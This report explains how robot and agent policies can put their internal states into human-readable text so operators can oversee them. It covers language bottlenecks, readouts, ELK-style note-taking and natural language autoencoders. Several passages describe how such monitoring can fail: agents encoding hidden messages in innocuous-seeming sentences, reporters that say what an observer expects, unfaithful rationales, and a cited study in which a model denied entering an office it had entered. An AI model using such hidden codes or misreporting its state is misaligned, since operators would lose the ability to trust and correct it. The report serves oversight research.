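# Routing the internal states of robots and agents through human-readable language for oversight

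## Why operators want readable internal states, and what the proposal assumes

Many robots and self-driving vehicles now run on neural networks, which turn camera images and other sensor readings into long arrays of numbers and then into movement. These numbers encode what the machine has registered about its surroundings and what it is about to do, but no person can read them. Several lines of research put human language between the sensors and the motors so that an operator (the person responsible for watching a machine and able to correct or stop it) can learn what the machine will do before it does it. Some designs have the machine write out its reasoning before it moves, and others translate its internal numbers into sentences as it runs. Two related approaches don't use free text. Concept bottleneck models use a fixed list of named facts, and legible planning makes the machine move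 in a way that reveals its goal.

### What sits between the sensors and the motors

A machine's policy is the learned function that maps its observations to actions. It is written π(a | o), the probability of action a after observation o. Between observation and action, the network computes a latent state, an array of numbers that holds its current picture of the world or its plan. Training determines what the array encodes, and nobody assigns a meaning to each number in advance, so a person can learn little by looking at it.

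Some machines also have a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change under different actions. The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) tests Dreamer in environments including a simulated kitchen, where it received a reward the first time it picked up each object. At every step, Dreamer combines its previous latent state, its last action and the new camera image into a new latent state. Training pushes that state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. Another component learns to predict the next latent state without seeing the next image, which lets Dreamer plan ahead. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the resulting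 state, and the two repeat this for sixteen steps in these experiments, producing a plan made entirely of numbers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use a world model to compare alternatives. Such an agent generates many candidate action sequences, adds up the reward the model predicts for each, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again from new sensor readings.

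Robot arms more often run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor actions. Google's RT-2, from 2023, gave the type its name. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives an example of its output in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Given a camera image and the instruction to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, RT-2 produces a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The 128, 91 and 241 set where the gripper goes along three axes, the next three numbers set its rotation, and 217 sets how far it opens or closes. Lee does not explain the leading 1, but it is presumably a flag for whether the task is over, which Gao and colleagues say RT-2 also predicts. They describe the position and rotation values as displacements,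 while Lee treats them as coordinates. The arm moves a few inches, the model receives a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one can.

RT-2 outputs one action per cycle. Many later VLAs output an action chunk, a short run of motor commands produced in one step. Gao and colleagues distinguish H, the number of commands the policy generates, from K, the number the robot executes before the policy receives a new observation. K is no larger than H. For example, H might be five and K three. With a larger K, the last command executed is based on an older observation, although a simple low-level controller may keep making small corrections in the meantime.

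A self-driving car can run on the same kind of model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, which takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion and outputs a path for the next six seconds or so. The path has 64 points, ten per second, each giving a position and a heading, and the network produces it as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. Alpamayo first generates a reasoning trace (text that a policy writes before it acts) that links a driving decision to the things in the scene that call for it. NVIDIA calls this trace a Chain of Causation. On a test vehicle, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds. By December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) was presenting Alpamayo as a way to guide the movement of robots as well as cars.

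### Red wine and a new carpet

This report uses an example from Barker and Leonetti throughout. A household robot has to bring its owner a glass of red wine, and its route runs through a room with a new carpet. The hallway would be longer but safer. Robots like this are no longer very unusual. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose vision-language model to a humanoid robot and had the robot tidy an unfamiliar kitchen and fetch medicine that was out of view when it was requested.

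Suppose the owner can see the robot's next motor command. It is a row of numbers like the one above, and even a perfect decoding ("move the gripper up four centimetres, keep it level") leaves out everything the owner cares about. The first commands may well be identical on both routes, since either way the robot must grip the glass and turn towards the door. Even when the robot rolls towards the carpet, the owner can't tell from the command which of at least three situations holds inside the machine. The latent state may contain nothing about the carpet, in which case the owner would want to tell the robot about it. It may contain the carpet and a prediction that the glass will arrive full, and the owner would then have to decide whether to trust that prediction. Or it may contain a predicted spill that training did not penalise, in which case the owner would want to change the robot's goal.

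Naming the action in words does not help much either. Barker and Leonetti give the example of a robot that announces it will "wipe the table". The listener does not learn whether the robot's model includes objects on the table, what would happen to them, or whether the robot has the right cloth. They conclude that a useful translation has to cover the predicted states of the world as well as the actions. Their other examples have higher stakes: the dose of medicine a hospital robot is about to give, or which possessions a cleaning robot is about to throw away.

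If an owner waits to ask a robot what it did, the harm may already be done and the answer may be false. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in text-only versions of the same situations, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the failures show why an operator would rather read the robot's internal state before it acts.

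*Alpamayo-R1* makes a similar case for written reasoning in cars. It lists three benefits: decisions can be checked and monitored as the car drives, people can read the rationales, and training gets a richer signal. Only the first two concern an operator. The third is a reason to add text even if nobody reads it, which helps explain why so many systems now produce some.

### Three ways to attach text to a policy

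Whether the text is of any use for oversight depends first on where it sits. Write o for the observation, z for the text and a for the action:

```
Strict bottleneck           o → z → a
Text-conditioned policy     o → z → a    and also    o → a
Readout                     o → a        and also    o → z
```

In a strict language bottleneck, all information that affects the action must first pass through the text. In a text-conditioned policy, the action depends on both the text and the observation, so information can reach the motors through a bypass, a route that skips the text. In a readout, the network produces the text alongside the action, usually from the same latent state, and does not use the text to choose the action.

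The mathematics is short. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the usual reasoning policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

The policy generates the text from the observation, then the action from both. A strict bottleneck is the special case in which the last term loses its o and becomes π(a | z). If the scene changes while the text stays fixed, the action can respond in a text-conditioned policy or a readout, but not in a strict bottleneck. If the scene stays fixed and the text is edited from "cross the carpet" to "go by the hallway", a strict bottleneck chooses the action from the edited text alone. A text-conditioned policy may follow the edit or ignore it, depending on how much it learned to rely on the text relative to the observation. With a readout, the robot still crosses the carpet because the text does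 not affect the action.

Foutter and colleagues divide the text into stages: a description of the scene, a justification, and a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". In their strongest definition, each stage may depend only on the one before it, and the path only on the named manoeuvre. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, with no "residual channel" through which the original scene could keep it in its lane. This is stricter than o → z → a, which would let the action depend on any part of the text.

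Most systems whose developers call them interpretable through language are text-conditioned policies or readouts. Alpamayo is a text-conditioned policy with a wide bypass around the written reasoning. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that generates the car's path can access, at every layer, the language model's full store of intermediate values, which covers the camera images, the prompt and the car's recent motion as well as the written reasoning. The robot system in *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) feeds its action component the latent states that accompany the reasoning and a rapid stream of new observations. Robots that split the work between a slow planner and a fast controller tend to have a similar bypass, because the controller needs to see what the robot is reaching for.

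*Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) comes closer to a bottleneck and is easy to mistake for one. The model writes a trace about how the scene will change and what the robot should do, and a single interface then carries the model's understanding and reasoning to the part that generates predicted video and actions. The interface passes on a vector computed from the network's hidden state at the end of the trace, not the words themselves. Because that hidden state also reflects the scene, the vector can carry information that a reader would not find in the trace.

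*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) presents a readout. It trains a robot policy to produce a short description of its next step alongside the motor command. Given the prompt "Next action?", the same model outputs the command with no description, so it can produce the action without the text. Barker and Leonetti's own system, Somniloquy, is also a readout, which translates Dreamer's numerical plans into sentences.

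Names in this literature are a poor guide to whether a running agent's decisions pass through text. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), the bottleneck applies during training. A language model looks at which past behaviour earned high rewards and writes a rule such as "I should go right in blue cells", which the learning algorithm uses to steer the next update of the policy. The procedure doesn't force individual actions through text once the agent is running. Methods that train robots with written reasoning may not keep it in the deployed system either. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes robots that reason in text from those that predict future images and those that compress their reasoning into latent states. It treats text as a convenient way to find out which signals help a policy learn, "not as the final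 deployment format".

### The five premises

Readable internal states are meant to let operators prevent harm by reading the text, including harm they would miss if they watched only the machine's movements. This works only if five assumptions hold.

1. The text contains what matters for safety. "Fetching the wine" would be accurate and useless. The owner needs the carpet, the route and the predicted condition of the glass on arrival. Alpamayo's developers had the same worry about earlier driving datasets, where explanations often amounted to advice that the car should be cautious, and they required their own traces to name a specific decision and the visible evidence for it.

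2. The text determines the action, or at least tracks what does. A strict bottleneck meets the first half of this premise by construction. The other two designs need the second half, which is to say that their text must be faithful: it must reflect the process that actually produced the action. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) builds the premise into its description of the system, in which people can understand the reasoning and the path correctly reflects it. Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, meaning reasoning that improves performance. Text can do that without being an account of how the policy chose.

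3. The words mean to the machine what they mean to the operator. When the owner reads "the way is clear", she takes it to cover the carpet. In training, the phrase may only ever have gone with an absence of furniture. Barker and Leonetti's translator learned its vocabulary from a hand-written program that turned the simulator's record of events into sentences, so a word's meaning there comes from the rule that produced it. The premise is that this meaning and the reader's coincide, including in rooms unlike the ones in the training data.

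4. The loss of capability and speed is affordable. Text takes time to generate, and a policy that has to act on text alone gives up whatever the text leaves out. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) points out that the world keeps moving while a robot computes, so that for a VLA a delay can decide whether someone receives a hot coffee or has it spilled in their lap. Cars have the further difficulty that the model must fit the computer on board, which is the subject of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The premise allows for some loss. It requires only that the oversight be worth the price.

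5. The operator can act on the text in time. She has to be reading, notice the line about the carpet, understand what follows from it and respond before the robot reaches the room. Her response then has to work. Barker and Leonetti imagine her saying "please take the wine the long way round via the hallway", and the text is actionable if a correction of that kind changes the machine's behaviour in the direction she intended. How long she has depends on the task. Gao and colleagues observe that response time settles which failures anyone can still correct, and a robot crossing a living room leaves more of it than a car approaching a junction.

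## Making an agent write down its state and read it back

Cunningham (2022), in *ELK Sub Note-taking in internal rollouts*, proposed a strict language bottleneck that applies only during an agent's training. Every so often, the agent has to write down what its latent state contains, lose that state, and continue from the note. The hope is that an agent trained this way will keep writing accurate notes after training, when its decisions no longer pass through them. The proposal was an entry in a prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

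### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that guards a diamond. A network receives images from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare many sequences, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good by human standards. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of these might end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it, so the predicted video would look perfect.

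The network can predict that video correctly only if its internal calculation somehow reflects the tampering. The designers can therefore attach a second output, a reporter, which reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

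Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts into words what the latent state holds about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree in simple cases, but after undetectable tampering, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that training would produce the translator, and if the people labelling the examples ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator because it copies the mistake.

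A readout for the wine robot could fail in the same way if it were trained on an owner's descriptions of camera footage, because its sentences might then cover only what the owner could have seen herself. Barker and Leonetti avoid this by taking their training sentences from the simulator's record, but a real living room has no such record.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 from 197 entries. Cunningham's proposal was one of a group of winning proposals that reward a reporter when another AI can use its answers. A guess about what a person would believe gives the other AI little information about the hidden facts, so accurate translation should earn a higher reward. In Cunningham's version, the agent itself has to use the answers.

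### How the agent takes a note

The proposal suits an agent that plans inside a world model, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Between two steps of a plan, such an agent has a single latent state, so there is an obvious place to interrupt it. During training, each planning step carries some probability of the following procedure:

1. An encoder turns the latent state into text, the note.
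2. The training program discards the latent state and all other information from before the interruption.
3. A separate language model rewrites the note.
4. A decoder turns the rewritten note into a new latent state, and the agent continues its plan from there.

```
Ordinary step    state → next state
Note step        state → note → rewritten note → new state → next state
```

Training rewards the agent for how well it does its task despite the interruptions. The agent is planning and not yet moving, so no new camera image arrives to fill in what the note left out, which makes the note step a bottleneck.

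This pressure encourages thorough notes but not readable ones, because gibberish that the decoder can interpret earns the same reward as a clear sentence. Four safeguards are supposed to make the notes readable.

The simplest method is a fixed coding function. The encoder produces a string of ones and zeros, which the function converts to text, turning common strings into likely sentences. It works like a text compressor run backwards. The inverse function converts the text back before decoding. The notes therefore look like ordinary prose from the start of training, but the function does not influence what the prose means. According to the proposal, the function is mainly an aid to early training, and very capable agents will probably not need it because they could learn grammar easily. A penalty on length keeps the notes short.

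The scheme depends mostly on the model that does the rewriting, which Cunningham calls the Synonymizer. It takes any text and returns a randomly chosen text that a person would judge to have the same meaning, though the style and structure may differ. For a first experiment, Cunningham suggests prompting GPT-3 to restate a paragraph. Suppose an agent began to encode its grip strength in the number of adjectives it used. The rewriting would randomly change that number, so the decoder would recover nothing from it and training would not reward the agent for using the code. The agent could pass information to the decoder only through differences that survive paraphrasing. People would also do some of the rewriting, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the quirks of one language model.

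The Synonymizer cannot ensure that an agent's sentences mean what people take them to mean. It keeps "the floor is wet" apart from "the glass is full", but an agent could consistently use each sentence to mean the other, and every paraphrase would preserve the swap. Cunningham acknowledges that paraphrasing alone produces only "a very weirdly regularized latent space". The link to human meaning has to come from training examples in which people wrote the notes. The designers might switch off one of the agent's sensors and supply the missing information as a sentence, or have the agent predict the next frames of a video while giving it a written description of them. An agent that reads these sentences as people do will perform better than one that gives them different meanings.

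Finally, the Synonymizer replaces any note that is incomprehensible or unrelated to the task with the same fixed sentence, which removes whatever information the note carried. This is meant to stop the agent from using irrelevant statements as a code and to keep its vocabulary close to the situations that the human-written examples cover.

Once the agent is in use, nobody interrupts its planning. The encoder still produces notes for the operator, but the agent continues from its original latent state, which keeps the detail a note would lose. The operator has indirect grounds for believing the notes, because in training, notes from the same encoder contained enough for the agent to continue its plan. Editing a note has no effect unless the designers let her interrupt the planning and make the agent continue from her version. Cunningham does not propose this, but the decoder would make it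 possible.

### The wine robot takes a note

Suppose the robot is still in the kitchen during training and has planned six steps of the carpet route. Its latent state represents a nearly full glass in the gripper, a doorway, the raised edge of the new carpet just beyond it, and a likely jolt when the wheels reach that edge. It also includes many finer quantities, such as the pressure on each finger. The training program triggers a note, and the encoder writes: "Carrying a nearly full glass of red wine. New carpet after the next doorway, with a raised edge. A jolt is likely there."

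The program discards the latent state. The Synonymizer returns, "Just through the door there is a ridge where the new carpet starts. The robot will probably get a bump from it, and the red wine it is holding is almost up to the rim." The decoder builds a new latent state from these two sentences. It has to fill in typical values for the finger pressures because the note did not mention them. The new state still includes the ridge and the full glass, so the robot can still predict a spill at the seventh step of its plan and compare the carpet with the hallway.

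If the encoder had left out the ridge, the seventh step would have shown a full glass crossing a flat floor. The robot would have chosen the carpet more often and, if its training penalised spills, lost reward. If training never penalised spills, leaving them out of the notes would not reduce the robot's reward, yet this is the robot whose owner most needs the notes to mention them. The proposal partly addresses this by training the state after a note step to resemble the state that an ordinary step would have produced. A predicted spill is part of that state whether or not it affects the reward. But it may be a very small part, so a rebuilt state can be close to the original on average and still be wrong about the wine.

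### Objections and replies

An agent that has to rely on notes may plan badly because, according to the proposal, text will keep the large, discrete facts and drop "the long tail of subtle probabilities". Under the proposal, though, the agent doesn't need to perform well using notes, as long as it gains something by making the main facts clear. This seems right for a scheme that uses notes only as a readout.

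However, it leads to a worse problem, which is that an agent might develop a capable way of operating for ordinary planning and a crude one for planning after a note. Cunningham describes the crude kind as a "degenerate" version of the normal internal state, and worries that an observer could learn little from its behaviour about the agent at full ability. The notes would then instruct the crude planner well but describe the capable one poorly. Training the two states to resemble each other works against this, but nobody can tell in advance how similar they would become. This seems the most damaging of the objections, because the operator's only reason to trust the readout is that both kinds of planning use the same state.

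Cunningham considers private meanings the biggest flaw. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes an easy form of hidden message, carried by the wording, from a hard form, carried by the choice of facts. The Synonymizer deals with the easy form. In the Center's example of the hard form, an agent makes up statements about the dark side of the moon and uses them as a code, because no observation would contradict them. A refusal rule can exclude statements about the moon, but it cannot exclude everything that is relevant to the task but unobserved. For example, the wine robot has not yet seen the living room, so it could write that the cat is on the sofa to signal a weak grip, or on the rug to signal a firm one. The Synonymizer would preserve the difference because the two sentences differ in meaning, and the refusal rule would not exclude them because a cat on the route is relevant to the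 task.

In reply, Cunningham suggests training several agents and swapping notes between them, so that one agent has to continue from another's note. They should all have learned ordinary English from the human-written examples, but they have no reason to agree about the cat. Cunningham expects the agents to converge on a shared code eventually, and a follow-up post describes a training scheme for two networks that is meant to prevent this.

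*Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* used bird photographs to test the expectation behind this reply. Its networks predicted 109 named features, such as a spotted wing, and then identified the species from those predictions. Training the two stages together pushed extra information about the species into the feature values. Feeding one network's feature values to another network's species classifier hardly changed accuracy, because the separately trained networks had encoded the extra information in very similar ways. These networks had started from the same pretrained image network. Networks trained from scratch did not share a code, although they also learned the task much less well. Feature values are numbers, and codes in sentences may behave differently. Still, robot policies built on the same vision-language model would also share a starting point, so swapping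 notes between them may remove less hidden information than Cunningham hoped.

Words may also fail when the agent does something no person has done. The proposal gives the example of a diamond that "disappears" by a method nobody understands. If the agent learned the word from examples in which someone carried the diamond off, it may not apply it to the new case. But language can describe many situations that people could not bring about themselves. If the vault talked a thief out of the robbery through incomprehensible persuasion, "the thief has been brainwashed" would still be a natural summary. The proposal leaves open whether an agent would extend words in the way a reader expects.

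For facts that no sentence can express, Cunningham would add a few "free bits", ones and zeros with no assigned meaning, to each note. Training should fill them with the most valuable information that language leaves out, and researchers could then focus on interpreting those few bits instead of the whole network. The bits deliberately let some information bypass language, but only a small amount and in a known place. The operator could see that the notes were incomplete before anyone could tell what was missing.

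### A built system that loses its memory

Cunningham reported no experiment and warned that even a simple demonstration might be very difficult. In the same year, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz built an agent with a similar central step (*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, 2022). Their agent moves through a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck has a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "gavagai", and a written instruction names the tag to collect. The agent can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck, so it has to remember which tag is where. The tags have a one in ten chance of moving at the start of each new trial.

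The agent also produces a message about its beliefs, which training ties to the true state of the building. Roy and colleagues wanted the message to have what they call causal faithfulness: if someone overwrites it, the agent's behaviour should fit the new message and not the old one. First they tried feeding the message back into the agent at the next step. Write m for the agent's memory, x for the new observation, z for the message and f for the learned update:

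m(t+1) = f( x(t+1), z(t), m(t) )

This produced no measurable gain in causal faithfulness over a plain readout. The memory already contained everything in the message, so the agent had no need to use it. They then replaced the current memory with one from an earlier time t′ in the same episode:

m(t+1) = f( x(t+1), z(t), m(t′) ), with t′ < t

After the agent's memory is rolled back to an earlier point, the message contains information that the memory lacks. For example, an agent whose memory predates its visit to the "dax" room can learn from the message where the dax is. Roy and colleagues describe three ways to train the agent after the rollback: reward it for success at the task, train it to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had, or train it to act as it would have without the rollback. They report that the method gave faithful explanations of the agent's behaviour and let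 them control the agent through the messages.

The failure of the first design is good evidence for Cunningham's decision to discard the latent state, since the agent doesn't use the message when its memory is intact. The experiment doesn't test the Synonymizer. The experiment's messages cover a small set of facts with known labels, which leaves little room for private meanings, and each message arrives with a new camera image. The version closest to the note-taker is the one in which t′ is always zero and the agent loses all its memory of the episode so far.

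### Rules in place of notes

The best-tested relative that uses free sentences is *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, which Srivastava, Colas, Sadigh and Andreas published in a journal in 2026. Its language model writes each training rule by comparing episodes that earned high and low rewards. In the two simplest tasks, the learning algorithm keeps a table Q(s, a) of the reward it expects after action a in situation s. When it updates the table, it assumes that the agent's next action will be the one that maximises

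Q(s, a) + λ · log π_rule(a | s)

Here π_rule is the probability that a language model assigns to the action after reading the rule, and λ sets how much weight the rule gets. As a control, the experimenters corrupted the rules, for example by labelling high-reward episodes as low-reward ones before the language model saw them.

| Task | What the agent does | With real rules | With corrupted rules |
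|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelect | Finds two blue balls among five from a partner's number messages | Reward 0.96, interpretability 0.97 | Reward 0.80, interpretability 0.65 |
| Maze | Crosses a 7×7 maze where coloured cells hint at the route | Matches ordinary learning in the first maze, learns faster in a similar new one | Learns the first maze more slowly |
| Builder | Describes coloured shapes for a partner to redraw | Partner redraws more accurately than without rules | Partner does worse than with real rules |
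| Birds | Describes a bird photograph for an image generator | Colour score 2.93, against 1.69 without rules | Colour score 1.43 |
| Grasp | Chooses where a robot arm should grip a heavy paper bag | Highest reward of the methods compared | Lower reward |

In SaySelect, any fixed code between the partners works, but people prefer the obvious one, in which "1" means ball 1. Interpretability here means only how closely the agent's behaviour matches that code, scored from 0 to 1. Ordinary learning found codes that worked but that no person would have guessed. With rules, the agents settled on the obvious code, and the rules themselves improved, from "choose action 4" for most messages to "choose the same action as Agent 1". Corrupted rules also gave more interpretable behaviour than no rules, so part of the effect may come from any guidance by a language model. The content of the rules clearly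 mattered too, since agents with corrupted rules earned much less reward.

Some of the learned rules went beyond what a language model would have guessed. When the experimenters made the partner use a scrambled code, the agent learned that code. In the bag task, a language model without experience of the rewards recommended the handles, while the learned rules shifted towards the middle or bottom of the bag, which suited a heavy load better. The rules also helped people solve an unfamiliar maze. Of fifty students, those given a learned rule needed fewer steps than those shown a map of the best moves in a similar maze and those given no help.

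None of this tests whether a sentence describes an agent's latent state at a given moment. A rule summarises many past episodes and stays the same until the next revision, which in SaySelect came every 500 episodes. The wine robot's owner might read "avoid carpets when carrying drinks" and still not know whether the robot has registered the carpet in front of it now. The interpretability score does not measure faithfulness either, since an agent that wrote nothing could get a perfect score by behaving conventionally. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* warns that generated rules could create false trust where safety is at stake.

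The maze results also show how much information was missing from the sentences. All the final rules included the meaning of red cells, but only 60% included the more complicated meaning of blue cells. When the experimenters removed the learned table and had a language model choose every move from the final rules, it solved none of the mazes in the time allowed. The model was Llama 2, from 2023, and a current one might do better, but the rules didn't include the locations of the walls. A note about the agent's current situation could at least include the nearest wall.

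## Translating hidden states into text alongside the agent's decisions

A readout plays no part in the agent's decisions, so the agent can still use details that the text leaves out. But the agent can also succeed at its task when the text is wrong, so training the readout requires some other standard of correctness. Somniloquy, the readout for Dreamer, uses a simulator's record of what happened. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which are for language models, a description counts as good if a second network can rebuild the latent state from it.

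### How Somniloquy learns to translate

Barker and Leonetti train Somniloquy's translator while the Dreamer agent is still learning its task. The training program repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in a simulator. The program stores each camera image, action and reward, together with the simulator's own record of where everything is.
2. Dreamer goes back over stored sequences and computes its latent states for them. The program cuts these into short runs.
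3. The narrator, the hand-written program that supplies the training sentences, describes the same stretch of time from the simulator's record.
4. The translator receives the run of latent states and predicts the narrator's description one word at a time.
5. The program adjusts the translator to reduce its error, which is the sum of −log p over the words, where p is the probability the translator gave to the correct word. A correct word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the error, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

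The translator has the same design as many systems that translate between human languages. An encoder turns the latent states into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder writes the sentence one word at a time, using those vectors and the words so far. During training, the decoder always works from the correct earlier words, but in use it has only the words it has already produced, so one mistake can lead to others.

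The simulator's record serves only as an answer key. Neither Dreamer nor the translator receives it as input, so a finished robot could translate its plans without it. Before acting, Dreamer imagines sixteen steps ahead, and the translator puts them into words. However, the translator learned from latent states that Dreamer computed with the help of camera images, while imagined states are computed without them. This limits the translation's accuracy to how closely the imagined states match those Dreamer would have computed with images.

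The designers also have to choose whether the translation error should change Dreamer. If it does, Dreamer and the translator train together on

L = L_world + 10 · L_translation

where L_world is Dreamer's usual training error. The factor of ten gives the translation error about the same size as the error in reconstructing images. Otherwise, the program blocks the translation error from reaching Dreamer, and the translator has to work with whatever the latent states already contain. Barker and Leonetti tried both. The translations were about equally good, and in the simulated kitchen the agent appeared to earn more reward, and earn it more consistently, when the translation error shaped its latent states. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, it made no significant difference to the reward. They use the first option by default.

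The choice affects oversight as well as reward. Suppose the narrator mentions carpets but the wine robot's reward doesn't depend on them. With the first option, training pushes information about the carpets into the robot's latent state because the translator needs it, so the robot is less likely to ignore them entirely. But the robot's policy chooses actions from that same latent state, so training the translator also changes the robot it is supposed to describe. An operator who wants to inspect an existing robot without changing it would need the second option.

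### How accurate the translations are

To measure accuracy, Barker and Leonetti translated a plan, had the agent carry it out, and gave the simulator's record of the result to the narrator. They then compared the narrator's description with the translation using BLEU-4, a score between 0 and 1 based on how many runs of up to four words the texts share. In Crafter, the score was high throughout training, even though the agent's latent states and policy kept changing. In the kitchen it was also good, but lower during training and more variable. Both environments were deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always had the same result, and each Crafter run used a single fixed world. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the translator would work in a house it wasn't trained on.

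BLEU can also stay high when a description gets an important word wrong. In a description of sixteen steps, replacing "full" with "empty" changes only a few of the word sequences that BLEU compares, even though that word matters most to the carpet's owner. Several other translation scores gave similar results.

Random environments need a different test, because an accurate translation of one possible future may not match the future that occurs. Barker and Leonetti built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. From each starting point, they had Dreamer imagine thirty plans, translated all of them, and compared each destination's frequency in the translations with its true probability. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which for two destinations is the difference in the probability of either one. If a teleporter sends the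 agent north half the time and 18 of the 30 translations have it going north, the distance is 0.1. The translations matched the true probabilities only "somewhat accurately".

If one in five of the wine robot's imagined trips across the carpet ends in a spill, an accurate translation of just one trip will show no spill 80% of the time. The owner needs translations of many trips and a count of the spills, and that count is only as reliable as the world model's probabilities.

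Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that neither test can separate a bad translation from a bad world model. When a translated plan doesn't match what happened, either the translator misread the latent state or the latent state was wrong. This is a serious gap if the aim is a faithful readout. When Dreamer wrongly predicts that the glass will arrive full, the faithful translation is "the glass arrives full", since the owner needs to know what the robot expects. But the test would score that sentence lower than one from a translator that guessed the spill from general experience.

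### What the narrator's vocabulary rules out

The translator can only produce words that the narrator can output, because the training program assigns a number to each of those words and the translator chooses among the numbers. If the narrator has no rule for spills, Somniloquy can never output text about one, however clearly the latent state represents it. An owner who reads "the robot takes the glass to the living room" might be reassured, but she can't tell whether the robot predicts no spill or the translator has no word for one.

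Designers can set the narrator to any level of detail, so they could add spills, stains and carpet edges. But they have to think of each danger in advance, and the dangers nobody thought of are among those where an operator most needs a readout. Barker and Leonetti note that people or a vision-language model could write the descriptions instead. This would give the translator a larger vocabulary, but it would also train it on what an observer can see, which is how the human simulator in the diamond vault arises.

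The translator can also help set goals that its vocabulary covers. In another experiment, an agent explored a small grid world at random for 50,000 steps with no reward. Barker and Leonetti then froze the world model and trained new policies inside it. For the goal "go to the red key", a policy earned a reward of 1 at the first imagined state whose translation contained those words. After 100 updates, the policies for all four goals they tried succeeded every time in the real grid world, as did policies trained with the correct rewards. An owner could in principle ask for the hallway in this way, if the translator had a phrase for it. The request takes effect through training, so she could not use it to redirect a robot that was already rolling towards the carpet.

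### Translations that choose the action

Two other systems use translated predictions to decide what the robot does. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a robot policy proposes several actions, and a Dreamer world model predicts the latent states that would follow. Wu, Tian, Swamy and Bajcsy fine-tuned a vision-language model to read those states, put the predictions into words and score the proposals. As Barker and Leonetti point out, this translator has orders of magnitude more parameters than Somniloquy's, and it learns from an already trained world model. DILLO, the system in *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), also puts predicted latent states into words to choose or veto actions.

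```
policy → candidate actions → predicted latent states → text → chosen action
```

In these systems the text can influence which candidate the agent chooses. If the description of the carpet route includes a tipped glass, the system can reject that route, and someone who edited the description could change the choice. But the text doesn't produce the candidates, so it can't help if they all cross the carpet. The agent's choices also provide some evidence of the text's accuracy, which a pure readout lacks, because misdescribed outcomes will lead to bad choices. That evidence covers only consequences that differ between candidates and count in the scoring.

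The policy in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* both announces and performs its next action. It gives an operator much less information, because the announcement doesn't include what the robot expects to happen to the wine.

### Natural language autoencoders

Somniloquy needs correct descriptions to learn from, and nobody has these for most networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at Anthropic that works without them. They tested it on language models, not robots. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. At every token, each layer computes an array of numbers called an activation, which corresponds to what this report calls a latent state.

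A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks:

```
activation h → verbalizer → explanation z → reconstructor → rebuilt activation ĥ
```

The verbalizer is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final linear step turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

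L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Neither network can do this at first, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this warm start, the two networks trained together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote explanations and received more reward when the reconstructor's output was closer to the original activation. A penalty discouraged it from drifting from the style of the summaries.

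The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

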